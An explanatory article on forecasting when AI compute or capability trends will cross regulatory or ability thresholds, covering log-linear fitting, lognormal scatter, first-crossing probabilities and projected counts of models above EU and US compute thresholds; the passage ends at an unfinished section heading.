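# Forecasting When a Threshold Will Be Crossed from a Fitted Scaling Trend

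## From a fitted scaling law to a predicted date

In trend extrapolation, a forecaster fits a curve to past measurements and extends it to estimate a later value or the date at which the curve will reach a given level. Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) apply it mostly to training compute, the amount of calculation used to make a model, and to measures of what finished models can do. Both have grown many times over within a few years, and the growth has looked roughly like a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) discuss the method alongside expert surveys, prediction markets and compute-based models of AI timelines in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review largely drafted by language models under human direction. They count its basis in observed data as a strength, but note that it assumes continuity and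 so cannot anticipate a breakthrough or a plateau.

Calculating a date from a fitted line takes one division. Most of the difficulty lies in dealing with the scatter of the data around the line and deciding which event the date refers to.

### The thresholds

Engineers measure training compute in floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, a class that includes models trained with more than 10^25 operations. In January 2025, the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Framework set another threshold at 10^26. Predicting when models will cross such thresholds has practical value because, as Kumar and Manning (2025) explain in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a government that underestimates how many models will cross its threshold may build too little capacity to apply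 its rules, or may burden far more companies than it intended.

Compute is only a rough proxy for capability. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) treats it as most useful as a first filter to pick out models for closer oversight, because better data and algorithms can raise capability with no increase in compute. Both thresholds have already been crossed. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks such figures, has put xAI's Grok 4 at about 5×10^26 operations. The dates left to forecast are when a model will first cross a higher threshold and when a given number of models will be above the existing ones.

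A threshold can also concern ability. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) used a threshold of one month, or 167 working hours. Part of their argument came from the researcher Richard Ngo, who reasoned that an AI able to beat most knowledgeable people given a month for the job would surpass humans at writing large applications, founding companies and making scientific discoveries. They added that new employees start to be useful after about a month, so a system with that horizon might pick up the context of a job as an employee does. They could not rule out that such a system would be capable of catastrophic harm. Their tasks cover only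 software and research engineering, and a month-long horizon on those tasks need not mean a month-long horizon in other work.

### Straight lines in logarithms

The natural logarithm is the inverse of the exponential function, so ln x = z means x = exp(z), where exp(1) is about 2.718. Two rules are enough here: ln(x·y) = ln x + ln y and ln(x^k) = k·ln x. By the first rule, multiplying x by a given factor always adds the same amount to ln x. Doubling x, for example, adds about 0.693, whether x goes from 1 to 2 or from 500 to 1,000.

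A power law is a relation y = A·x^k. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

ln y = ln A + k·ln x,

which is a straight line of slope k when both variables are plotted as logarithms. Doubling x multiplies y by 2^k wherever on the line one starts. With k = 0.5, for instance, it takes four times the compute to double y.

An exponential trend is straight on a different kind of chart. There the vertical axis is logarithmic and the horizontal axis is the ordinary calendar:

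ln y = a + b·t.

Here a is the logarithm of the trend value at time zero and b is the yearly log slope. The trend value grows by a factor of exp(b) each year, and its doubling time is ln 2 / b. For example, Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* reports that the training compute of notable models has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010, so b = 1.48 and the doubling time is 5.6 months. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling about every 5.2 months.

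In an invented example with simpler numbers close to these, a quantity's fitted trend doubles every 6 months, so it quadruples each year and b = ln 4 = 1.386. The threshold is 64 times today's fitted level.

### Errors that multiply

Real measurements scatter around the line. The usual way to fit one is log-linear regression: take the logarithm of each measurement and choose the straight line that makes the sum of the squared vertical gaps as small as possible. Kwa and colleagues did this for the logarithm of time horizon against release date, and found a doubling time of 207 days with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. The model behind the procedure is

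ln y = a + b·t + e,

where e is the error of a single observation. In the original units the error becomes a factor:

y = exp(a + b·t) · exp(e).

This error is multiplicative, so an error of +0.5 puts an observation at 1.65 times the trend value, whether that value is ten or ten million. An additive error would shift the observation by the same number of units at both levels. That is usually implausible for a quantity that grows a thousandfold, because noise large enough to matter at the end would have been much larger than the quantity itself at the start.

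The residual spread σ is the standard deviation of the errors in natural-log units, and in the invented case it is 0.5. If the errors are normally distributed with mean zero, then y at any given date is lognormal, meaning that its logarithm is normally distributed. About two thirds of observations then fall between 0.61 and 1.65 times the trend value, and about 95% fall between 0.38 and 2.7 times the trend value.

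A lognormal distribution is skewed, so its mean is higher than its median. Half of the errors are positive and half negative, so the fitted curve exp(a + b·t) gives the median at each date (the median trend). The expected value at each date (the mean trend) is higher, at exp(a + b·t + σ²/2), because a positive error raises the value by more than an equally large negative error lowers it. An error of +0.5 adds 65% to the trend value, while an error of −0.5 removes only 39%. For σ = 0.5, the mean is 13% above the median.

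### From a law in compute to a trend in time

Many scaling laws have compute on the horizontal axis, and a law of that kind contains no dates. To get them, the forecaster needs a second relation for the growth of compute itself. Suppose that

ln y = α + k·ln C and ln C = c + g·t,

where C is compute and g is its yearly log growth. Substituting the second into the first gives

ln y = (α + k·c) + k·g·t.

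The power law in compute has become an exponential in time, with a = α + k·c and b = k·g. If compute quadruples every year and k = 1, the slope is the same as in the invented case, and the doubling time is six months. With k = 0.5, the doubling time would be a year.

Economists of technology call this relation Sahal's identity. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) checked it on 51 products in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, using cumulative production in place of compute and unit cost in place of y. For solar modules, cumulative production grew at a log rate of 0.318 a year and the exponent was −0.380. Their product, −0.121, matches the yearly log change in cost, a fall of about 11% a year. But when the input grows at a perfectly steady rate, the paper's regression estimate of the exponent equals the time slope divided by g as a matter of algebra. The agreement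 therefore shows that production grew smoothly, and is no evidence that production drove the cost down. Lafond and colleagues say that cost falling with production and cost falling with time are observationally equivalent in that case.

The two descriptions give different predictions once g changes. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, work through the conversion for METR's time horizon. In their model, the horizon depends on effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by a factor for the quality of the algorithms. Better algorithms come from experiments, which also need compute, so in the long run the algorithm factor grows at a fixed multiple, m, of the growth rate of experimental compute. If training compute and experimental compute both grow at rate g, effective compute grows at (1 + m)·g and the horizon at γ·(1 + m)·g,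 where γ is the exponent a laboratory would measure by training larger models with the same algorithms. So k in the conversion is γ·(1 + m), which is larger than γ, and halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the horizon.

Whitfill and colleagues' evidence for a constant γ comes from models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, where compute varies but the algorithms stay nearly the same. Once each combination of family and benchmark had its own level, a single slope explained 91% of the remaining variation in log horizon over about four orders of magnitude of compute, or 95% after a correction for models with an inefficient balance of size and data. The fit is decent, though they do not call the evidence decisive. It covers only two families, many of the horizons are imputed from benchmark scores, and the points flatten somewhat at the top.

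They then replaced steady compute growth with OpenAI's own spending projection, under which growth slows from about 2028. This moved the predicted date for a one-month horizon at 50% reliability from 2029 to 2033. The delay depends heavily on their assumption that compute, not research labour, limits the improvement of algorithms. That assumption rules out a software-only acceleration, in which AI systems speed up AI research without more hardware. If labour also matters and keeps growing, the delay should be shorter.

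One independent reason to doubt that g will hold is that training runs may soon stop getting longer. Epoch AI estimates that frontier runs have been getting 1.4 times longer each year and that runs beyond about nine months make little economic sense. The trend reaches that limit around 2027 (90% interval 2025 to 2029). Longer runs have supplied about a third of the growth in compute since 2018. Once runs stop getting longer, developers could compensate with more chips, or compute could grow more slowly.

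Errors in compute enter the forecast by the same route as its growth. Write u for the scatter of compute around its own trend and v for the scatter of y around the compute law. The combined error in ln y is then k·u + v, and if the two are independent,

σ² = k²·σ_u² + σ_v².

A regression of ln y directly on the date already has both kinds of scatter in its residuals. A forecast that starts from the compute law and assumes a path for compute includes only v, so it will look too certain. Lafond and colleagues openly make this kind of assumption. In their hindcasts, they fitted the model to data from before a past date and compared its forecasts with what followed, but they supplied the true later figures for production. Their accuracy results therefore depend on knowing the future input, which no AI forecaster does.

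An error in g is worse than scatter because its effect on ln y grows with time: it equals k times the error times the number of years. Kumar and Manning had two estimates for the growth of compute across all AI work: 6.3-fold a year from historical training runs, and 3.4-fold from an analysis of chip supply, chip efficiency and the share of chips that go to AI. They gave the lower estimate three times the weight, which they call a subjective choice, and got 4.1-fold. With k = 1, a 64-fold rise in y takes 2.3 years at the higher rate and 3.4 years at the lower one.

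### The crossing date

Let T be the threshold. The median trend reaches it at the time t* for which ln T = a + b·t*, and therefore

t* = (ln T − a) / b.

The numerator is the remaining distance to the threshold, in log units, and the denominator is the distance the trend covers in a year. In the invented example, time is measured from today, so a is the logarithm of today's fitted level and ln T − a = ln 64 = 4.159. Dividing by 1.386 gives a crossing date 3.0 years from now. Counting doublings gives the same answer, because a 64-fold increase is six doublings of six months each.

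"Today's fitted level" is the height of the line today, which may differ from the newest model's score. If that model scores one residual spread (0.5) above the line, a forecaster who extends the trend from the model instead of the line starts 0.5 closer to the threshold. The predicted date is then 0.5/1.386 = 0.36 years earlier, or a little over four months.

The slope matters far more. Kwa and colleagues illustrate this with OpenAI's o1, which had a horizon of 39 minutes. Later models have much longer horizons, but the same arithmetic applies. One month of work is about 257 times as long, or eight doublings, so at 218 days per doubling the trend reaches one month 4.8 years after o1's release. If o1's true horizon were half as long, the date would be delayed by one doubling time, or 0.6 years. If the doubling time were twice as long, the delay would be 4.8 years. In the invented case, the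 corresponding delays are 0.5 and 3.0 years.

The forecaster has to make several decisions before applying the formula, and each can change the predicted date. The forecaster must choose which event to predict, such as the median trend reaching T, the first model exceeding T or the tenth model exceeding T. Some model will probably lie above the trend line and cross T before the trend does. The forecaster must also choose which models and years to include in the fit. METR's one-month date falls around mid-2029 with the full series, but could come in 2027 or sooner with only the models from 2024 and 2025. Finally, the forecaster must choose whether to report the mean or the median trend. The mean trend is higher, so it reaches any threshold earlier.

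The error spread may not be 0.5 everywhere. It may differ between early and recent models, or between well-measured and badly measured ones. The errors may also be correlated. Kwa and colleagues test every model on the same tasks, so an unusually easy set of tasks raises all the horizons together, which shifts the level of the line more than its slope. Lafond and colleagues model shocks that accumulate from year to year, which can move the quantity far from any line drawn today. The trend may also not be straight. The four-year delay that Whitfill and colleagues find for the one-month horizon comes entirely from allowing the line to curve.

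## Deciding what counts as crossing the threshold

Four different events can hide behind a single forecast date. The median trend may reach the threshold, or a first model may exceed it. A stated share of new models may exceed it, or the number of models above it may reach a stated total. In the running example, one fitted line and one residual spread put these events more than a year apart, assuming one release a month with independent errors:

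| Event | Years from today | Relative to the median trend's crossing |
|---|---|---|
| 16% of new models exceed the threshold | 2.6 | 4 months before |
| The chance that some model has exceeded it passes 50% | 2.75 | 3 months before |
| The median trend reaches it | 3.0 | – |
| The expected number of models above it reaches ten | 3.8 | 10 months after |

### The first model above the threshold

In the example, the logarithm of the trend rises by 1.386/12 = 0.1155 a month. With σ = 0.5, that is 0.231 standard deviations a month. A model released j months before the median crossing exceeds the threshold only if its own error is larger than 0.231·j standard deviations, and the chance of that is

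p = 1 − Φ(0.231·j),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The chance is 8% for a model released six months before the median crossing, 24% at three months and 41% at one month.

No single model released before the median crossing has an even chance of exceeding the threshold. But each month brings another attempt, and the threshold stays uncrossed only if every model so far has fallen short. With independent errors, those probabilities multiply:

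P(some model has crossed by J months before) = 1 − Φ(0.231·J) · Φ(0.231·(J+1)) · Φ(0.231·(J+2)) · …

This comes to 19% at six months before the median crossing, 42% at four months, 56% at three months and 91% on the date itself.

The three-month lead depends on the spread, the slope and the number of releases. If σ were 1.0, the probability would pass 50% nine months before the median crossing. Halving the slope would have the same effect, because the formula depends only on the ratio of the monthly rise to σ. The lead would be about six months with four releases a month, and close to zero with one release a quarter. Forecasting the first crossing therefore requires a release rate, which can't be determined from the fitted line.

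The calculation also requires the models' errors to be independent. If all the models shared a single error, the probability of a crossing would reach 50% only when the median trend crossed the threshold, however many models developers released. Shocks that accumulate from month to month require a first-passage calculation, which estimates when a random process will first reach the threshold.

### Real differences and measurement error

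The residual spread combines real differences between models with measurement error. Some models are better or larger than the trend predicts for their date, and one of these can cross the threshold early. Others only appear to be above the trend because they were measured inaccurately. If all the scatter were measurement error, every model's true value would lie on the trend line, and every crossing before the median crossing would be false.

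Suppose that in the running example real differences have a standard deviation of 0.4 and measurement errors have a standard deviation of 0.3. The variances add to 0.25 (0.16 + 0.09), which gives the total spread of 0.5. The chance that some model has truly crossed now passes 50% two months before the median crossing instead of three. Accounting for measurement error moves that date by only a month, but it leaves a lot of doubt about whether any particular model has crossed. If a model released three months before the median crossing has a measured value exactly on the threshold, on average only 64% of its measured lead over the trend is real (0.16/0.25), and the chance that its true value is above the threshold is about 30%.

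Residuals alone cannot show how much of the spread is measurement error. Estimating that requires repeated measurements of the same model, or a test of the measuring method on models with known values. Many developers do not disclose their training compute, so Epoch AI estimates it from benchmark scores. When Epoch AI tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. If the errors are roughly lognormal, their standard deviation is about 1 in natural-log units, which is twice the whole spread in the running example.

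Whether a model counts as having crossed 10^26 operations can depend on the error in its compute estimate. In the data behind Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), the first model above that level was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025. Epoch AI estimated its compute at 4.6×10^26 from hardware and training time, so the estimate would have to be too high by a factor of 4.6 for Grok-3 not to have crossed. The estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 is 1.5×10^26, but Epoch AI labels it speculative and gives a probable range of 5×10^25 to 2×10^26, so that model may or may not have crossed.

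### Why records behave differently from typical models

The first model to exceed a threshold also sets a new record, so a forecast of the first crossing is a forecast of when the record will reach the threshold. In the running example, the best model to date is typically at about 1.5 times the trend value. The record rises in jumps, but on average it runs parallel to the median trend, a little over three months ahead.

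A line fitted only to record-setting models will have about the right slope but will be too high for typical models. The date it gives is already an estimate of when the first model will cross the threshold, so moving it earlier to allow for scatter would count the scatter twice. The slope is right only while the models' spread around the trend and the rate of releases stay constant. If developers release more models each year, the gap between the best model and the median grows, and a line through the records is too steep. Measurement error also biases the fit, because a model is more likely to hold the record if its measured value is too high.

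In *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, Erdil and Sevilla (2023) studied real sequences of records. They used 1,731 world records from 25 categories of speedrunning, in which players compete to finish a video game as fast as possible. They also used 1,552 record improvements on 435 machine-learning benchmarks, from data ending in November 2021.

They compared the timing of records with a simple model in which every attempt is an independent draw from a distribution that never changes. Under this model, records should become rare very quickly. Beating a record that ranks in the top 10% of attempts takes ten more attempts on average. The new record will rank at about the top 5%, and beating that one takes twenty. Each gap should be about 2.7 times as long as the one before it. In both data sets, the gaps between records stayed constant or lengthened slowly.

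A rising trend would explain this. In the running example, the whole distribution moves up every month, so about three in ten releases set a new record, and that proportion does not fall over time. If the distribution were fixed, the thirty-sixth release would have only a 1 in 36 chance of setting a record. But a rapidly growing number of attempts would also keep the gaps between records steady, so we can't conclude from the timing of records alone that typical models are improving. Erdil and Sevilla object to this second explanation because it can fit any series of records when both the distribution and the number of attempts are free to vary.

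Improvement size followed a power law in the number of records already set. The exponent was about −0.93 for speedruns and −0.57 for the benchmarks, where improvement was measured in the log odds of an error. On the benchmarks, the tenth improvement was therefore typically about 27% as large as the first. Improvements scattered around this decline with a standard deviation of about 1 in natural-log units, so a 95% range for the next improvement spans a factor of about 54. About one improvement in 50 should be ten times larger than the recent norm.

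They then held back the last improvement on each of 254 benchmarks and tried to predict it. The power-law model had a mean error of 16.9%, against 24.0% for a forecast of no improvement. A model with exponential decay did almost as well, at 17.3%, so the evidence for shrinking improvements is much stronger than for a power law in particular.

When the gaps between records stay steady but the improvements shrink, the curve flattens. With an exponent of −0.57, total progress after n records grows roughly as n^0.43, so a straight line through the early records would reach a distant threshold too soon. It is unclear how far this carries over to other measures. The benchmark scores were percentages with a ceiling, which training compute and time horizons don't have, and the longest series had only 13 improvements.

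### A stated share of models

The date at which a share q of new models exceeds the threshold follows from the median crossing date t*:

t_q = t* − z_q·σ/b,

where z_q is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability q. For q = 50%, z_q is zero and the formula returns t* itself. For q = 16%, z_q is about 1, and in the running example the date is 0.5/1.386 = 0.36 years earlier. The share refers to models released at that date, and it is higher than the share among all models released so far.

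The spread has its largest effect when the threshold is far above the median. Suppose the median model uses 10^24 operations and the threshold is 10^25. If one standard deviation is a factor of ten, the threshold is one standard deviation away and 16% of models exceed it. If one standard deviation is a factor of about 3.2, which is half as large on a log scale, the threshold is two standard deviations away and only 2.3% exceed it.

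If the median grows fivefold in a year, to 5×10^24, the threshold is only a factor of two away, or 0.30 on a base-10 log scale. With the wide spread, the share of models above the threshold rises from 16% to 38%. With the narrow spread, it rises twelvefold, from 2.3% to 27%. A regulator who saw 2.3% of models above the threshold and assumed that the share would grow in proportion to compute would expect about 11% the following year, less than half of the 27%.

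These shares also assume that the errors are normally distributed even far from the centre and that their spread is constant. Both assumptions strongly affect a forecast of a small share but have little effect on a forecast of the median crossing.

### A stated number of models

The number of models above the threshold depends on both the share that exceed it and how many are released. In the running example, adding up each model's chance of exceeding the threshold gives an expected count of two by the time the median trend crosses it, and ten about ten months later. Doubling the number of releases would double the expected count at every date without changing the trend.

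Kumar and Manning forecast such counts for models above fixed levels of training compute. They used Epoch AI's database of notable models, which includes a model if it is highly cited, expensive to train, widely used, state of the art or historically significant. They fitted their trend to 296 models from 2017 to 2023 and left out 2024 because new models take some months to enter the database.

They start from the total compute available for AI, not a trend line for individual models. They add random variation to that total's 4.1-fold yearly growth. They assign 40% of the compute to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The rest goes to running models, experiments and other uses.

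The simulation then divides the training compute among models of different sizes. Let s be a model's size relative to the largest model of its year. In the historical data, the share of compute that went to models of size s or smaller was close to s^h, with h between 0.9 and 1.1. At h = 1, models within a factor of ten of the largest receive 90% of the compute, the next tenfold band receives 9%, and so on. The simulation draws models at random from each band until it has used up that band's compute.

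The size of the largest model is a separate assumption that strongly affects the result. Kumar and Manning let the largest run take between 5% and 50% of the year's training compute. In their illustration, a 5% share leaves room for about 56 average-sized models in each tenfold band, compared with five at a 50% share.

They ran the simulation 1,000 times. Their median forecasts for the cumulative number of models, with 90% intervals, were:

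| End of year | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 | Above 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 0 (0–0) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 2 (0–5) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 10 (1–20) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 27 (9–56) |

Each year adds more models than the last, though the percentage growth slows. The intervals imply a very wide range of dates for reaching a given count. The number of models above 10^26 reaches 50 in early 2028 at the median, during 2027 at the upper end of the interval, and after 2028 at the lower end.

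As a check, Kumar and Manning applied the method to 2020–2023, and their 90% intervals contained every observed count. They regard this as considerable evidence for the forecasts, which seems too generous. They had used data from those years to choose the parameters, so the check was not a hindcast, and several of the counts were zero.

The intervals are also narrower than the real uncertainty because they account for the growth rate, the exponent h and the size of the largest run, but not for models missing from the database. One possible correction is to assign smaller models more of the compute, with h between 0.5 and 0.7. This raises the median count for 10^25 at the end of 2028 from 165 to 359, above the top of the published interval. Other choices change the median less. Putting 70% or more of all compute into training gives 221, and changing the weight on the faster historical growth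 rate gives between 150 and 195.

Epoch AI starts its projection with the largest training run. It multiplies investment, hardware performance per dollar and training time to get that run's compute, which grows 4.6-fold a year in the median scenario. It then places the other models below that run using the residuals from a log-linear regression of compute on date, and assumes the number of notable models grows by 18% a year. This is close to the calculation above, in that it takes a share from the observed scatter and multiplies it by a number of releases.

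Epoch AI's median projection for the number of models above 10^26 is about 10 by 2026, 30 by the start of 2027, 80 by 2028 and over 200 by 2030. The first two figures are close to Kumar and Manning's forecasts for the ends of 2025 and 2026, but Epoch AI's count reaches 80 about a year sooner than theirs. By 2030, its conservative scenario has 61 models and its aggressive scenario has 528. Using the scatter observed in a very different year can change the counts by a factor of two. That choice and the number of models released affect the projection more consistently than investment in the largest run does.

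The count also depends on how a model is defined. Epoch AI counts separate training runs, so it treats DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model because DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further. Counting every deployed variant would give a larger number.

### Thresholds that move with the largest run

A regulator could instead cover every model within, say, a factor of ten of the largest one to date. If the threshold rises at the same rate as the trend, the trend never reaches it, so there is no crossing date to forecast.

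For each year from 2025 to 2028, Kumar and Manning expect a median of 14 to 16 new models within a factor of ten of the largest, with 90% intervals that run from 6 to 35. Their counts above fixed thresholds are cumulative, so comparing them directly with these annual figures exaggerates the difference between the two kinds of threshold. Taking differences between the yearly medians for the 10^25 threshold gives about 22 new models in 2025 and 48 in 2028. This annual number still rises every year, but much more slowly than the cumulative total.

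The relative count stays stable largely because the simulation assumes the same distribution of compute relative to the largest model every year. Epoch AI instead extrapolates 11% annual growth in the number of models near the top, which gives 11 such models in 2030, and its other scenarios give 3 and 56.

A steady caseload would suit a regulator. But if a model's danger depends on its absolute capability, the moving threshold would release models from scrutiny as larger ones appeared, even though the older models were no less dangerous than before. A fixed threshold has a related problem, because better algorithms make the models just above it more capable over time.

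### The legal thresholds and the latest counts

Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act (text on ai-act-law.eu), a model above the 10^25 threshold is presumed to have high-impact capabilities, the basis for classing it as a systemic risk, but the provider can contest this. According to the law firm Freshfields, a provider may also have to notify the European Commission before training ends if it can foresee that the model will cross the threshold. For a single company, the relevant date is therefore when it can first foresee crossing, which may be well before the model exists.

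These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026, as Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) sets out. The Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect in July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems but not the systemic-risk duties, according to Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force*.

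In May 2025, shortly after Kumar and Manning published their forecast, the US Commerce Department announced that it would rescind and not enforce the AI Diffusion Framework, which used the 10^26 threshold. California used the same figure in the frontier AI law it passed later that year.

The available counts are too old to test the forecasts properly. Epoch AI lists 33 models above 10^25, the newest from about mid-2025, and another 22 that it could not rule out. The 33 alone fall just inside Kumar and Manning's interval of 32 to 64 for the end of 2025. Only Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4 have estimates above 10^26. Adding Grok 4, which the list omits, would bring that count to three, the bottom of the forecast interval. Because the list is incomplete, these counts are minimums and cannot show that the forecasts were too high.

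The number of models that cross the threshold matters to the people who must apply the law. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff when its new powers took effect. Bertin Martens of the think tank Bruegel expects hundreds of models to pass 10^25 in the next few years, according to *歐盟AI法規面臨競爭與企業出走壓力 智庫籲重審標準* on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網.

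The Commission can change the threshold by delegated act, without reopening the law. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany had already pressed for a higher one by mid-2025. In April 2026 the Commission still had not committed to an update, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is 77 models above 10^25 at the end of 2026 and 81 above 10^26 at the end of 2028, so raising the threshold tenfold would postpone about the same caseload by roughly two years.

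## Fitting the line in logarithms and checking the errors

The forecaster has to estimate the line's slope, level and residual spread, so far treated as known, from a limited number of observations. The choice of fitting method alone can move the predicted crossing date by years.

### A line through five observations

The forecaster first chooses which observations to use, applying the same rule to the whole period. For example, using all the models from the early years but only the best recent ones would make the line too steep. The forecaster then takes the natural logarithm of each value and fits a straight line by least squares.

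Suppose the running example has five yearly observations, in units where today's trend value is 256. The threshold is 64 times higher, at 16,384.

| Years from today | Observed value | Logarithm | Fitted value | Residual (in logs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.82 | −0.20 | 1 | −0.20 |
| −3 | 4.9 | 1.59 | 4 | +0.20 |
| −2 | 13 | 2.56 | 16 | −0.21 |
| −1 | 117 | 4.76 | 64 | +0.60 |
| 0 | 172 | 5.15 | 256 | −0.40 |

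The least-squares slope is

b = Σ(t_i − t̄)·ln y_i / Σ(t_i − t̄)²,

where t̄ is the average date, here two years ago. The numerator is 13.86 and the denominator is 10, so b = 1.386. The line passes through the average of the logarithms, 2.77, at the average date. Today it is therefore at 2.77 + 2·1.386 = 5.55, which is ln 256, and it crosses the threshold 3.0 years from now. The squared residuals add up to 0.65. Dividing by three (five observations minus the two fitted numbers) and taking the square root gives a residual spread of 0.46.

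### The same data without logarithms

A forecaster could also skip the logarithms and choose the exponential curve that minimises the squared gaps in the original units. This method is called nonlinear least squares, and on the same five observations it gives a very different date:

| | Least squares on logs | Nonlinear least squares on raw values |
|---|---|---|
| Trend value today | 256 | 181 |
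| Doubling time | 6.0 months | 10.7 months |
| Crossing date | 3.0 years | 5.8 years |
| Crossing date if the latest observation were twice as high | 2.5 years | 3.2 years |

The raw fit mostly follows the two largest observations. Its value for four years ago is 8.1, about ten times the observation, but this gap of seven units adds almost nothing to the sum of squares. For small errors, the squared gap in the original units is roughly the squared log error times the square of the trend value. On a trend that quadruples every year, each observation therefore counts about 16 times as much as the one from the year before, so doubling the latest observation moves the raw fit's crossing date by 2.6 years and the log fit's by about half a year.

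Each method suits a different kind of error. *Is this scaling nonlinear?* (2016) explains that least squares on logs gives the maximum-likelihood estimate, the one that makes the data most probable, if the errors are lognormal and their spread is the same along the whole line. Nonlinear least squares gives the maximum-likelihood estimate if the errors are additive and normal with constant spread. Most statistical packages assume constant spread by default when they fit a curve, according to *Optimizing biomass estimates of savanna woodland at different spatial scales*, so a forecaster can adopt this error model without choosing it.

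Additive errors are as implausible here as in any fast-growing series: the raw fit has a residual spread of 26 units, 32 times the first observation. We can also compare the two error models by asking how probable each one makes the five original values. At their best fits, proportional errors make them about 550 times as probable as additive errors do. (The calculation for the log fit needs a factor of 1/y for each observation, which converts a probability density for ln y into one for y.)

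METR's measurements also suggest proportional errors. METR (2026) reports that the error bars on its time horizons have historically been a factor of about two in each direction, and are wider for recent models. For Claude Opus 4.5, the estimate was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, a factor of 2.7 below the estimate and 4.2 above it. Logarithms are still the better scale for such data, but the spread varies between models even on that scale, and an unweighted fit does not account for this.

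Biologists have had the same argument about allometry, the study of how a quantity such as metabolic rate varies with body size. Packard (2024), in *Data transformation and model selection in bivariate allometry*, would abandon the log transformation because a line fitted in logs can misrepresent the original data. He proposes fitting several curves with several error models to the raw values and selecting the best. Defenders of logarithms reply that biological variation is mostly proportional, and that raw fits assuming errors of constant size are biased at small values, as *Assessment of a Takagi–Sugeno-Kang fuzzy model assembly* recounts. Packard's proposal is reasonable if the candidates include proportional errors. For exponential growth over several years, I would expect models with proportional errors to fit best by a wide margin, as they do here.

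### The hyperbola that seemed to fit METR's data

An online post, *Hyperbolic trend with upcoming singularity fits METR capabilities estimates*, shows what can happen when someone mixes the two methods. Its author proposed that the time horizon H follows

H = A/(t_c − t)^q,

which becomes infinite at the date t_c. With q = 1, 2 and 3, the fits put that date in November 2025, May 2026 and November 2026. The curve with q = 2 reached a one-month horizon only about a month before becoming infinite. Even with q = 1, the mean squared error was a third of that of an exponential, which the author took as a reason to expect faster progress.

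A commenter then looked at the code and found that the author had fitted the hyperbola to the raw values and the exponential to their logarithms, then compared their squared errors in raw units. That comparison favours whichever curve was fitted to the raw values, whatever its shape. In the five-point example, both curves are exponentials, but the log fit has almost five times the squared error of the raw fit when measured in raw units. Measured in logs, the raw fit has nearly 13 times the squared error of the log fit.

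When the commenter fitted the exponential to the raw values too, its total error was 0.107, compared with 0.141 for the hyperbola with q = 2. The exponential also fit better when both curves were fitted in logs. The author agreed and put a correction at the top of the post.

The corrected comparison is fair, but its exponential was still fitted to the raw values rather than their logarithms, so it follows the latest models closely. Its slope of 1.84 a year means a doubling time of 4.5 months, and it reaches 167 hours in December 2027. The log fit to METR's full series gave a date about a year and a half later. The two data sets differ slightly, but much of the gap is probably because a raw fit gives little weight to the early models.

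*On the thermodynamic origin of metabolic scaling* (2014) avoids the problem by first checking that the scatter in its data is proportional and lognormal. It then fits every candidate curve in logs and compares the curves on their log residuals.

### What the residuals can show

The usual checks are plots of the residuals against the date and against the fitted value. When the date is the only predictor, both plots have the same pattern because the fitted logarithm is a straight line in time. The plot against fitted values adds information only if the regression has other predictors.

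Residuals that are negative at both ends and positive in the middle mean growth has slowed, and the opposite pattern means it has sped up. If the spread of the residuals changes along the line, the fit may need weights. Long runs of residuals with the same sign suggest correlated errors.

To test for curvature, the forecaster adds a term c·(t − t̄)² to the line and checks whether c differs clearly from zero. In the five-point example, the estimate of c is −0.11 with a standard error of 0.13, and its 95% interval runs from −0.67 to 0.44, so the test finds no evidence of curvature. But if c were −0.11, the trend would peak at about 1,400 in four years and never reach 16,384. With so few observations, the test can't distinguish a crossing in three years from no crossing at all, so passing it is very weak evidence for a straight line.

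Whether a trend looks curved can also depend on the scale. *What is complex allometry?* examines the metabolic rates of Madagascan cockroaches. In logs, adding a squared term clearly improved the fit (P = 0.003), which suggests a curve. On the raw values, a plain power law, which is straight in logs, fit well enough. The paper treats this as a problem with the transformation, but the raw fit could equally have given the smallest animals too little weight to reveal a bend among them. In a forecast, the small values are the oldest ones, so a bend that appears only in logs may be a change in growth that happened years ago. Refitting without the earliest observations would show whether that change still affects the forecast.

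To check whether the residuals are normal, the forecaster sorts them and plots them against the values expected from a normal distribution. Normal residuals fall close to a straight line, but taking logs does not guarantee this. D'Agostini notes in *Fits, and especially linear fits, with errors on both axes* that if a measurement has normal errors in its original units, its logarithm has approximately normal errors only when the relative error is small. With a 50% error, a measurement one standard deviation too high raises the natural logarithm by 0.41, while a measurement one standard deviation too low reduces it by 0.69.

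Non-normal errors have little effect on the estimated slope unless there are extreme outliers. They matter more for forecasts of the first crossing, but a small sample has few or no observations in the tail to check them against.

### How much each observation counts

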